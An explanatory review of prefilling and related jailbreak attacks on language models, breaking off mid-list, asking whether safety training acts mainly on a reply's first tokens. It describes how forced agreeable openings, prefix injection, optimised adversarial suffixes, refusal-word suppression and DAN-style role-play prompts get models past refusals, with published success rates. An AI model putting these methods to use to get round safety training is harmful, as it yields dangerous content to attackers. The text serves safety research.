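# Prefilling attacks as early evidence that safety training acts mainly on a language model's first output tokens

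## How a reply is produced and what prefilling changes

A prefilling attack gets a language model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, as if the model had begun to comply, and the model continues from there. From 2023 on, researchers found that models which refused a harmful request without prefilling would often answer it with prefilling. Researchers later compared models before and after safety training at each position in the reply, and found that they differed most in the first few words. Together, these findings suggest that safety training acts mainly on how a reply begins. How much the attack alone can show is less clear, and depends on how a model produces text.

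### One token at a time

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The program may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities. When it draws at random, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

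Write $x$ for the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is a product of next-token probabilities, a standard formula that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for any sequence of tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the request and on everything already in the reply. Given the first five words of a reply, a model computes the same next-token probabilities whether it generated those words or somebody typed them in.

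A product of probabilities can also be tiny because of a single factor. Suppose a harmful reply needs three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.001 and each of the next two a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The whole reply then has a probability of about 0.0008. If somebody else supplies the first token, the same unchanged model produces the other two with a probability of 0.81.

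### Base models, aligned models and refusals

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it fills in the right name and then continues with stray facts and leftover web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, answers in two sentences.

Two kinds of training account for most of the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict the replies in example conversations, token by token, much as in the original training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes the replies that this second model scores highly more probable. Lambert points out that fine-tuning adjusts the model per token, while RLHF works on the whole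 response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the pattern, applied both in turn to GPT-3 and added a per-token penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. In this literature, "aligned model" usually means only a base model that has been trained in this way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

For some years, refusals began with one of a few phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two aligned models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) could still use the probability of a single leading token, such as "I", as a proxy for refusal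 in two small open models.

The habit is weaker in newer systems. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how GPT-5's training moved away from flat refusals towards safe redirection and partial answers that leave out the dangerous detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 replies from 16 recent models and found that refusals were still generally explicit but were softened, mainly by offering safer alternatives. A program that detects refusals by searching for stock apologies is therefore likely to miss more of them now than in 2023.

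### Where the assistant's turn begins

A formatting rule called a chat template turns a chat into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. The template puts a marker before each message to show whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant, and usually another marker after it. It ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model's first token goes in the next position. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that without this last marker a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

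Markers vary from model to model. Hugging Face shows two chat models that use different markers even though both were trained from the same base model, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists separate sets for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In all of them, the position that matters here is just after the assistant's turn opens.

Prefilling puts text in that position. Whoever controls the token sequence writes the first $k$ tokens of the reply after the opening marker and leaves the turn unfinished. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put this formally. In ordinary generation the model's first token is a draw from $P(\cdot \mid x)$. Under prefilling, a fixed sequence $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ takes the first $k$ places, and free generation starts one place later:

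$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The request stays as it was, and so do the model's weights. From position $k+1$ on, the model can still produce a refusal.

Prefilling also has legitimate uses. Hugging Face's example starts the reply with the first characters of a data format, so that the model completes the data instead of adding conversational text. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to fix the output format, skip preambles and keep a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature, and according to its *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 on return an error when a request ends in a partly written reply.

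Whether someone can prefill a reply therefore depends on their access to the model. An ordinary user of a chat service controls only the text of their own message, and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) includes this limit in its account of what an attacker can do. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the whole sequence, including the start of the reply.

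Prefilling works slightly differently in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the template gives the reasoning its own field. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning field before generation starts, while prefilling the reasoning leaves it open. Prefilling the answer therefore fixes how the answer begins and also prevents the model from reasoning first.

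### Three ways to get an agreeable opening

The least intrusive way to control how a reply begins is to ask the model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced a family of attacks called prefix injection, in which the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with given words, though the model may decline. Instructions about format can have a similar effect even when no attack is intended. When Epifantsev and colleagues gave their two models multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, the most probable next token was almost always an answer letter. This was true even of questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused most of the time when the options were left out.

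An attacker can also use automated search to find a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by searching for strings of tokens to add to the request. Here too the model generates the opening itself, but the attacker has tuned the prompt to elicit it.

Or the attacker writes the opening, which is prefilling. Some papers from 2023 call this a priming attack.

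The product formula shows why these are different experiments. Split the reply into an opening $o$ and a continuation $c$:

$$P(o, c \mid x) = P(o \mid x) \times P(c \mid x, o)$$

Asking and optimising both replace the request $x$ with another prompt, which can change both factors. If the attack fails, the model may not have produced the opening, or it may have produced it and then refused. If the attack succeeds, the altered prompt may also have made the continuation more likely. Prefilling keeps $x$ unchanged and sets the first factor to 1, so the output is a sample from the second. Because only prefilling fixes the opening, its results are the most direct evidence of how safety training affected the rest of the reply.

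### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a reply judged harmful under a given attack. Researchers can choose which requests to count as harmful and how to judge the replies.

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several replies is harmful, so the number of attempts affects the reported success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 styles of prefill in five variants each, so to keep the comparison fair, they also sent every request 115 times with no prefill.

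Researchers must also choose a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The cheapest is string matching, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Some versions check only the start of the reply, as *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) did in a study of needless refusals. Other judges include classifiers trained for the task, general chat models given written grading instructions, and people. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases.

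These judges can give very different scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into low-resource languages. Its success rate was 96.0% according to string matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a chat model following a published rubric. When they read 50 replies selected from one of the target models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English and contained neither a refusal phrase nor a harmful answer.

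Better judges exist, but their accuracy varies widely, even among judges of the same type. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked automated judges against human majority votes on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the replies that people had marked harmful, with some false alarms, while three chat models caught between 6% and 65%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) got much better results from chat-model judges that broke the decision into parts, the best of which agreed with human labels on 92.3% of one dataset. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since that dataset's three annotators reached an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 would be perfect.

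Prefilling also makes it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. A string matcher that checks the start of the full reply is checking the tokens the attacker wrote, so it will count a success even if the model refuses a few words later. A more careful judge can also err by attributing the attacker's words to the model. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by showing their two judge models only the request and the text that the target model had generated. They counted a success only when both judges rated the reply as seriously helpful to the harmful purpose. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons within one paper that use the same judge and number of attempts are more reliable.

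### Comparing probabilities directly

A success rate is behavioural evidence: it records what a model outputs under chosen inputs. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can also compare an aligned model with its base model at each position in a reply. The measure they use is the per-token Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position $k$ it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

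where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$, and each $\pi$ is the next-token probability under one of the two models. In words: give both models the same request and the same reply so far, take the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for each possible next token, and average these logarithms, weighting each token by how probable the aligned model makes it. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is large when the aligned model favours tokens that the base model makes improbable.

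The comparison can use text that neither model wrote. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers from a third model, so they could compare the models at positions that an aligned model would rarely reach on its own. A high value shows that training changed the probabilities at that position, but not in which direction. Changes in tone or layout count as much as changes in willingness to comply.

Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal. If a model were trained this way, a forced opening would replace the tokens that training had most affected, and the rest of the reply would come from something close to the base model. Prefilling attacks would then be expected to succeed. But they would also be expected to succeed if training had shifted the later probabilities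 substantially towards refusal, but not enough to outweigh an agreeable opening, so success alone does not show that training acted mainly on the first tokens.

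## Asking for an agreeable opening, 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users found ways around its refusals the same day. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected the first of these methods, which included asking the model to play a role, write fiction, or give examples of how an AI should not behave. Users called such prompts jailbreaks and shared them on Reddit and Discord.

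The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student posted it on Reddit in December 2022. It told ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow the usual rules. Within days, some users found that it had stopped working and suspected OpenAI had stepped in, so they posted reworded versions. In the fifth version, ChatGPT lost points whenever it dropped the character.

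Some of these prompts also specified how the reply should begin. The DAN prompt specified that replies start with the character's name as a label, as Wei and colleagues later pointed out. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from the year after ChatGPT's release and sorted them into families by wording. The DAN family was the earliest and most widespread, and its most typical prompt included a sample of the reply format. A reply could also open with agreement in the character's voice. Fortune (2023) described a prompt that cast the chatbot as the user's evil confidant. When asked how to pick a lock, the chatbot first eagerly agreed, then gave the steps.

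These prompts are poor evidence about the effect of openings because they contained so much else. Prompts in the DAN family averaged 426 tokens, only a few of which specified the reply's label. A fixed label was also not enough to make a prompt succeed. When Wei and colleagues tested several popular role-play prompts on GPT-4, one succeeded on 75% of harmful requests and another on none, although both called for a label at the start of the reply.

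### The prefix injection experiment

In July 2023 Wei and colleagues published the first systematic attempt to explain why jailbreaks work, and they built simpler attacks to test their ideas. In one of these, prefix injection, the prompt contained the harmful request and an instruction, given twice, to start the reply with a particular sentence. The main version used a sentence that gleefully agreed to the request and dismissed the rules, while a control version used only "Hello!"

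"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 through their APIs. In these tests, the attacker could rewrite the user's message but not the system prompt or the earlier conversation.

The main test used 32 harmful requests. The team took half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, using every harmful example in it, and adapted the other half from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful replies. The developers had used such examples to guide safety training, which made these requests hard targets. The team tested 30 methods on them, including the unaltered request and the controls, and set the temperature to 0 so that each model gave its most probable reply. They labelled the replies by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the reply was both harmful and on topic.

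The table gives attack success rates for prefix injection and for refusal suppression, a related attack in which the prompt included rules against the usual wording of refusals.

| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, "Hello!" | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, gleeful agreement | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 28% | 16% |
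| Refusal suppression, rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's rates for prefix injection work out to seven successes in 32 requests with the agreeable sentence, two with "Hello!" and one with no attack. A gap of five requests on one model could be luck, but the gap was wider on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with nine successes for the agreeable sentence and one for "Hello!". The choice of words therefore probably mattered, and an instruction to begin in a set way did little by itself.

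Wei and colleagues did not separate the agreeable sentence's effect as part of the prompt from its effect as the opening of the reply. The prompt contained the sentence and asked the model to begin with it, so changing it to "Hello!" also changed the tone of what the model read before it wrote anything. They also did not test prefix injection by itself on their second, larger set of 317 requests, where they tried only the three strongest attacks. Attacks that combined prefix injection with other methods did far better, reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3, but those results cannot be credited to the opening.

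The labels also did not record how useful a harmful answer was. Wei and colleagues thought many of the answers looked informative, but *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) later found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. The 22% is best read as a rate of harmful compliance, regardless of how useful the answers were.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues explained prefix injection by what they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Their account has two steps:

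1. The instruction to begin with a certain sentence looks harmless. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence.
2. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows a sentence of eager agreement. What the model learned from that text now weighs heavily against refusing, so it goes on to answer the request.

This also explains the weak result with "Hello!", since a refusal can easily follow a greeting. The same explanation fits refusal suppression, whose rules make the words that usually begin a refusal less likely. The model therefore starts an answer, and once it has started, it is far more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal.

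The team thought that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective. They gave the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose objective combines a reward for preferred replies, a penalty for divergence, and a term for predicting pretraining text. Developers therefore trade safety against those other aims even while training for it.

Competing objectives is a theory of why one influence on the next token outweighs another, and it does not depend on how far into a reply safety training reaches. Training might have made refusal more likely at every position and still have lost to the pull of an agreeable opening. It might equally have changed only the first few tokens. The account would hold in both cases, and it need not be confined to openings at all. One of the popular role-play prompts asked for a moralising rant first, then a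 set sentence that dismissed it, then the answer. GPT-4 complied with half of the requests in this form, although the agreeable sentence came well into the reply. (That prompt had plenty of other role-play instructions, so it is not a clean test.)

Wei and colleagues came closest to a claim about the opening in a different experiment, on requests written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. They thought such requests worked for a separate reason: models had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but safety training had probably not covered it. When they encoded only the request, the attack succeeded on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. When they also asked for the reply in Base64, the rates rose to 34% and 38%. They concluded that the model's "partially decoded prefix guides refusal behavior", meaning that what it has generated so far affects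 whether it then refuses, and that prefix injection exploits the same property.

That inference is reasonable, and the effect was larger than for prefix injection. But the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the text of the reply. A model might also be worse at refusing in Base64 at any point in a reply, because its training included few refusals written that way.

Because the models were closed, the team could not examine them further. It acknowledged having only "indirect confirmation" of its hypotheses and called for open copies of safety-trained models that researchers could study in detail. Later work, such as *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), tested the continuation step inside open models.

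### Why automated attacks aimed at the opening

Researchers who searched for attack prompts by computer had targeted the opening of the reply for a more practical reason, which was to reduce computation. A search needs a score to improve. Scoring the full reply for harmfulness takes a lot of computation, because the program must generate a long reply token by token and then trace the effect of each change in the prompt back through every step. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* instead used the probability that the reply begins with a chosen piece of abusive text, one to three tokens long, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. The paper justified this by observing that a model that begins with harmful output will usually continue with more, without further help from the attacker.

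The paper also recorded exceptions. In fewer than ten cases, Vicuna, an open chat model, opened with an insult and then took it back. In one of them, it said that it was joking and had been programmed to be polite. The automatic check still counted these replies as toxic because it only searched for the abusive words, but they show that a small aligned model could retract an abusive opening.

Zou and colleagues took up the idea in July 2023 and gave two reasons for not aiming at a complete harmful answer. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one an attacker picks. A specific answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a single string of tokens that would work for many requests when added to the end of the user's message.

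They had a reason for not aiming at the first token alone, too. A prompt can make an agreeable first word likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Their target was therefore a short affirmative phrase that also restated the request. Writing $x'$ for the request with the added string and $o^{*}$ for the target opening, the search tried to minimise

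$$\mathcal{L}(x') = -\log P(o^{*} \mid x')$$

This score depends only on the probability of the opening. Zou and colleagues had the intuition that a model that begins this way enters a kind of "mode" in which it goes on to produce the harmful content.

Their results mostly supported this. For each of two open models, they optimised one string on 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted an attack as successful only if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, not if it merely repeated the target phrase. Most of the harmful content therefore came from a part of the reply that the search did not score.

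Zou and colleagues found that, across 388 harmful requests, asking for an agreeable opening in plain words was much less effective than adding a string they had optimised on several open models and then transferred to closed ones.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asking for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
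| Optimised string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |

(The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, count a success if any of eight replies was harmful.)

One reading is that the models usually declined to write the agreeable opening when asked, and that the optimised string got them to write it. Some of the strings contained fragments of a readable instruction to begin agreeably, so the search had partly reproduced prefix injection. But the string, like any change to the prompt, may also have affected the continuation directly. The success of the target implied that an agreeable opening and a harmful continuation tend to occur together under these prompts, but it did not show that the opening caused the continuation.

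Zhu, Amos and colleagues later reported in *AdvPrefix* (2024) that targeting the standard affirmative phrase often led to incomplete or unrealistic answers. They got better results with openings chosen to suit each model.

### Declining the opening, or refusing after it

Wei and colleagues first checked whether a reply refused the harmful content, so they labeled a refusal the same way whether or not it began with the requested opening.

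GPT-4 complied with 7 of the 32 requests, or 22%, and refused the other 25. This rate does not show how often it wrote the agreeable sentence. If it wrote the sentence all 32 times and then refused in 25 cases, safety training clearly had a strong effect beyond the opening. If it wrote the sentence only in the seven cases where it complied, nothing in the results suggests such an effect.

Claude v1.3's score of zero is just as hard to interpret. The paper prints only one of Claude's failed prefix injection replies, in which Claude immediately apologizes and refuses without writing the requested sentence. Claude did not reject every prompt in this format, since it correctly answered a harmless question about unicorns under the same instruction, a question it failed under two of the role-play prompts. However, the check recorded only whether the answer was right, not whether the reply began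 as instructed.

Both kinds of failure occur in other experiments. *AmpleGCG* (2024) examined optimised strings that scored well on the target phrase as a whole but failed in use, and found that they often failed at the first token, where the model began a refusal and then continued it. The opposite failure appears in one of the GPT-4 replies printed by Wei and colleagues, which decodes a Base64 request, repeats it in plain English and then refuses. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found a similar reversal in a harmless task, where optimised strings pushed models to give a planted fact as their answer. In the failures with one kind of target, the model stated the fact and then argued against it.

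Checking whether each failed reply contained the requested sentence would have separated the two cases for prefix injection. From October 2023, researchers began to write the opening themselves, so the model could no longer decline to write it.

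## Writing the opening directly, October 2023 to spring 2024

With an open-weight model, researchers could write the agreeable opening themselves, so any refusal had to come after it.

### Forcing agreement on four open models

In October 2023, Zhang, Guo and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University published this experiment in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. They tested four open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had released with their search method. At each of the first four output positions, they raised the score of a chosen token so far that the model always began with the same short phrase of agreement. This has the same effect as typing the phrase in at the start of the response.

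The models sometimes still refused after agreeing. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second intervention, which blocked certain words common in refusals for the rest of the reply. They then tested each intervention separately. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model marked as harmful, including when the prompt only asked for the same opening.

| Condition | Vicuna-7B | ChatGLM2-6B | Marcoroni-7B | Llama-2-7B variant |
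|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the opening | 87% | 54% | 64% | 24% |
| Forced opening only | 81% | 84% | 84% | 64% |
| Later tokens only | 68% | 50% | 71% | 30% |
| Both interventions | 91% | 87% | 89% | 69% |

(The Llama-2 variant is a version that an outside developer had fine-tuned, not Meta's own chat model.)

Forcing the opening produced harmful replies more often than asking for it on three of the four models, by 20 to 41 percentage points. On Vicuna, it produced them slightly less often. Wang, Chen and colleagues later studied position more generally in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* and also found that simple, readable text was very effective at the start of the output.

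Zhang and colleagues print two replies from failed prefix injections, in which the prompt asked the model to begin with a given phrase. Neither reply contains the phrase, so in at least some failures the model declined to write the opening. Both replies also begin by continuing the user's sentence, which can happen when a prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the team left that marker out, the models may have behaved differently than they would in a normal chat.

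The forced opening mattered more than the second intervention on every model. Adding the second to the opening raised the harmful rate by 3 to 10 points, while dropping the opening and keeping the second lowered the rate by about 18 to 38 points. However, the judge was weak, since it was Marcoroni-7B, one of the four models under test, and was given each reply without the request. The team also gave no rate for unaltered requests, so the result for the later tokens alone has no baseline.

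A second measure counted the replies that contained none of a list of refusal phrases. With only the opening forced, 59% of Vicuna's replies still contained a listed phrase, yet the judge marked 81% as harmful, so at least 40% were both. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often gave the harmful answer with a disclaimer. The count is rough, because the list included words such as "illegal", which can also appear in a fully compliant answer. But the disclaimers most likely came from safety training, which would mean that its effects reached well past the fourth token without preventing the harmful answer.

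Adding the second intervention raised the share of Vicuna's replies that contained no listed phrase from 41% to 92%. This increase is less impressive than it looks because the intervention blocked some of the words on the list.

The team also varied the opening phrase while keeping both interventions on. Cutting it to a single word lowered the harmful rate from 87% to 56% on ChatGLM2 and from 69% to 33% on the Llama-2 variant, but by only about 6 points on the other two models. Lengthening it to promise detailed instructions changed the rate by about 3 points at most. Replacing the first word with another agreeable one lowered the rate by 17 points on ChatGLM2 but made little difference on the other models.

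In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked for the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 people. In the printed examples, the unattacked models replied that they had no such information or could not share it. With both interventions and an opening that promised the information, between 88% and 100% of replies contained something in the right format, which was all the test checked. The team matched some of these details to real web pages, but the four models gave four different email addresses for the same person. The opening seems to have led the models to supply the kind of text it promised, whether or not they had the information.

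### The pull of an unfinished answer

Others who tried forced openings around this time also attributed their effect to text prediction. *Breaking RLHF Safety and How to Fix It*, a LessWrong forum post written between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3, reported that a forced opening of a few words was enough to make Llama 2 answer dangerous requests. Its author suspected that next-word prediction was "baked in much more deeply than the safety fine-tuning", and that this made it hard for the model to abandon a partial answer.

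"Deeply" here refers to how firmly training had fixed one habit compared with another, not to how far into a reply safety training reaches. The author also noticed that Llama 2 usually refused when a stray marker or even extra spaces followed the partial answer, so the agreeable words alone did not rule out a refusal. The post suggested training models on answers that switch to a refusal partway through, an idea that researchers tested in 2024.

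In November 2023, Yin, Ding and Liu, three psychologists at Tsinghua University, gave a similar account in *Alignment is not sufficient to prevent large language models from generating harmful information*. They compared pretraining to Freud's id and alignment to the superego. Apart from the Freudian terms, their argument is close to Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives.

The evidence was a handful of examples. In one, a request for an offensive joke ended with the start of an insulting sentence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an older model that continued whatever text it received, finished the sentence and then immediately refused the request.

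The same methods failed on Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model. When Yin and colleagues examined its probabilities at the end of the prompt, the most likely next token was a line break, followed by "I", which often began an apology. They thought both tokens let the model change direction without breaking the flow of the text. To test this, they searched for a string that made both less likely. When they added it, the model produced the joke. The test supports their account only weakly, because the string could have affected the model in other ways. It does suggest that where an opening stops could matter as well as its content.

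### Short and long openings

In December, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) took up this idea in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They wrote an opening that began to comply and stopped mid-sentence, on the intuition that backtracking from there would be difficult for a model.

The team tested two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 chat model and two of Vicuna on 485 of the AdvBench requests, keeping the other 35 for developing the attack. The short opening agreed to the request and restated it. The long opening added the first few words of an answer. A base model wrote the long openings from examples, and the team aimed for text that showed compliance without supplying the requested content.

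Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe content, labelled all the replies. One member of the team also labelled the replies from Llama-2 7B by hand.

| Condition | Llama-2 7B, human label | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Short opening | 35.3% | about 20% | 22.9% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Long opening | 90.9% | 66.2% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

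(The figure of about 20% follows from the 3.3-fold increase that the team reported between the two openings.)

Vega and colleagues' results for Llama-2 7B do not fit well with the simplest reading of prefilling attacks, which is that safety training changes only the first few tokens. Their short opening restated the request, so it usually ran to ten words or more, much longer than the few tokens that begin a refusal, but it led to a harmful reply only about a third of the time. Adding a few more words that started the answer itself raised the rate to nine in ten.

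Some of the failures with the short opening may have been vague or irrelevant replies, because the labels recorded only whether a reply was harmful. But some replies in the study were clearly refusals. Vega and colleagues describe one in which the model began to answer and then immediately wrote that it could not fulfil the request.

The 91% for the long opening also needs careful reading. Vega and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it gave some harmful content, even if the model later backtracked, because an attacker would already have what they wanted. That rule is sensible for measuring risk, but it means the 91% includes replies in which the model backtracked too late. The rule also did not require the content to be accurate or specific. Vega and colleagues noticed that some successful attacks produced only very general, or possibly wrong, information.

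Llama Guard's mistakes support the same conclusion. Under the long opening, 31% of all Llama-2 7B's replies, or about a third of the harmful ones, were harmful according to the human but safe according to the classifier. Another 6% were the reverse. Vega and colleagues believed that the classifier relied too much on apologies and stock refusal phrases and too little on the rest of the reply. If so, many of these harmful replies also contained refusal language, as Vicuna's had in Zhang and colleagues' test, and Llama-2's safety training was still affecting the text well after the opening.

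The backtracking explanation fits the difference in results between the two openings, but the experiment did not rule out others. The long opening had more tokens, began the answer, and stopped mid-sentence, and any of these could have caused the increase. A fairer test would have included an opening of the same length that agreed without starting to answer, and another that started to answer but ended on a complete sentence.

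### Prefilling a closed model

Vega and colleagues left closed models out of their study because a company can stop users from writing the start of a reply. But Anthropic offered developers a prefill feature for Claude at the time.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used the feature in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (April 2024). The name "prefilling attack" appears to come from this paper, after Anthropic's word for the feature. Others continued to use "priming". *Sockpuppetting* (2026) introduced another name and found that forced openings still worked on newer open-weight models such as Qwen3-8B.

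The paper's main result was a 100% success rate on the Claude models. The attack combined a prefilled opening with a specially written prompt template and repeated attempts. The opening alone succeeded much less often.

Repeated attempts raise the success rate, so the 100% means that a patient attacker could get a harmful answer to every request in the test. But the lower rate for the agreeable opening alone implies that Claude often did not comply after it.

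For models that reveal token probabilities, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a different attack. They wrote a prompt template, then made random changes to a string added to it, keeping those that made the model more likely to begin its reply with a particular agreeable token. Zou and colleagues had avoided targeting a single token, but a single token was enough when combined with the template. The attack had a 100% success rate on all three sizes of Llama-2 chat and on R2D2, a model trained to resist Zou and colleagues' attack.

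The search scored only the first token, so its success is some evidence that the opening matters. But the template stayed in the prompt throughout and, like Zou and colleagues' strings, could also have made a harmful continuation more likely.

### Length and commitment

Soon after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, tried forced openings of different lengths on it. According to The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue*, Llama 3 could still refuse if the opening was too short, and longer openings succeeded more often. But when the opening was too long, the model produced only a warning about the amount of text and then a refusal.

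In Haize Labs' tests, Llama 3 became less likely to refuse as the opening grew longer, at least up to a point. It sometimes refused after a short agreeable opening, so the words already in the reply did not always lead it to comply. These results do not support Haize Labs' broader conclusions that language models may not understand what they are saying and that Llama 3 could not examine its own words as it produced them.

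That gradual change is awkward for the simplest reading. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, success should rise steeply over those positions and then level off. Haize Labs, though, had another model write the start of a harmful answer and used that as the opening. A longer opening therefore contained more of the answer, and its length and its degree of commitment to the request rose together. (If the lab's judge read the whole reply, some of the increase could even have come from harmful text in the opening itself.)

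The earlier experiments suggest that starting the task had an effect that further agreement did not. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a longer promise of help had almost no effect once the model had produced four agreeable tokens. In Vega and colleagues' test, a few words of actual answer more than doubled the success rate on Llama-2 7B. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams used different models and judges, and Zhang and colleagues also suppressed refusal words later in the reply. Qi and colleagues later varied length more systematically, with forced openings of 5 to 40 tokens, though these too came from harmful answers.

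The models also differed too much for one account of safety training to explain them all. Vicuna was almost as vulnerable to the short opening as to the long one. Its attack success rate was about 85%, according to a judge known to miss harmful replies, which left little room for an increase. Its results therefore cannot show whether starting the answer made any difference. Before any attack, Vicuna 7B complied with 6.4% of the requests, while Llama Guard flagged no harmful replies from either Llama-2 model.

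The effect of model size was less clear. Vega and colleagues concluded that the larger Llama-2 model was safer against their attack. With the long opening, the attack succeeded 51% of the time on the larger model and 66% on the smaller one, but with the short opening the rates were about the same. Two model sizes, scored by a judge that made many errors, are not enough to establish a trend.

Vega and colleagues thought that differences in safety fine-tuning could affect how well a model withstood a forced opening, and they left it to later research to determine which methods worked best. The contrast between Llama-2 and Vicuna supports their view. Both models nearly always refused the unaltered requests, but when both were given the same short opening, Llama Guard flagged nearly four times as many harmful replies from Vicuna 13B as from Llama-2 13B.

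## What prefilling alone could and could not establish

Getting from the success of forced openings to the claim that safety training acts mainly on the first tokens takes six steps:

1. The aligned model rarely gives a harmful reply to the request alone.
2. The same model often gives one after a forced opening that agrees to the request.
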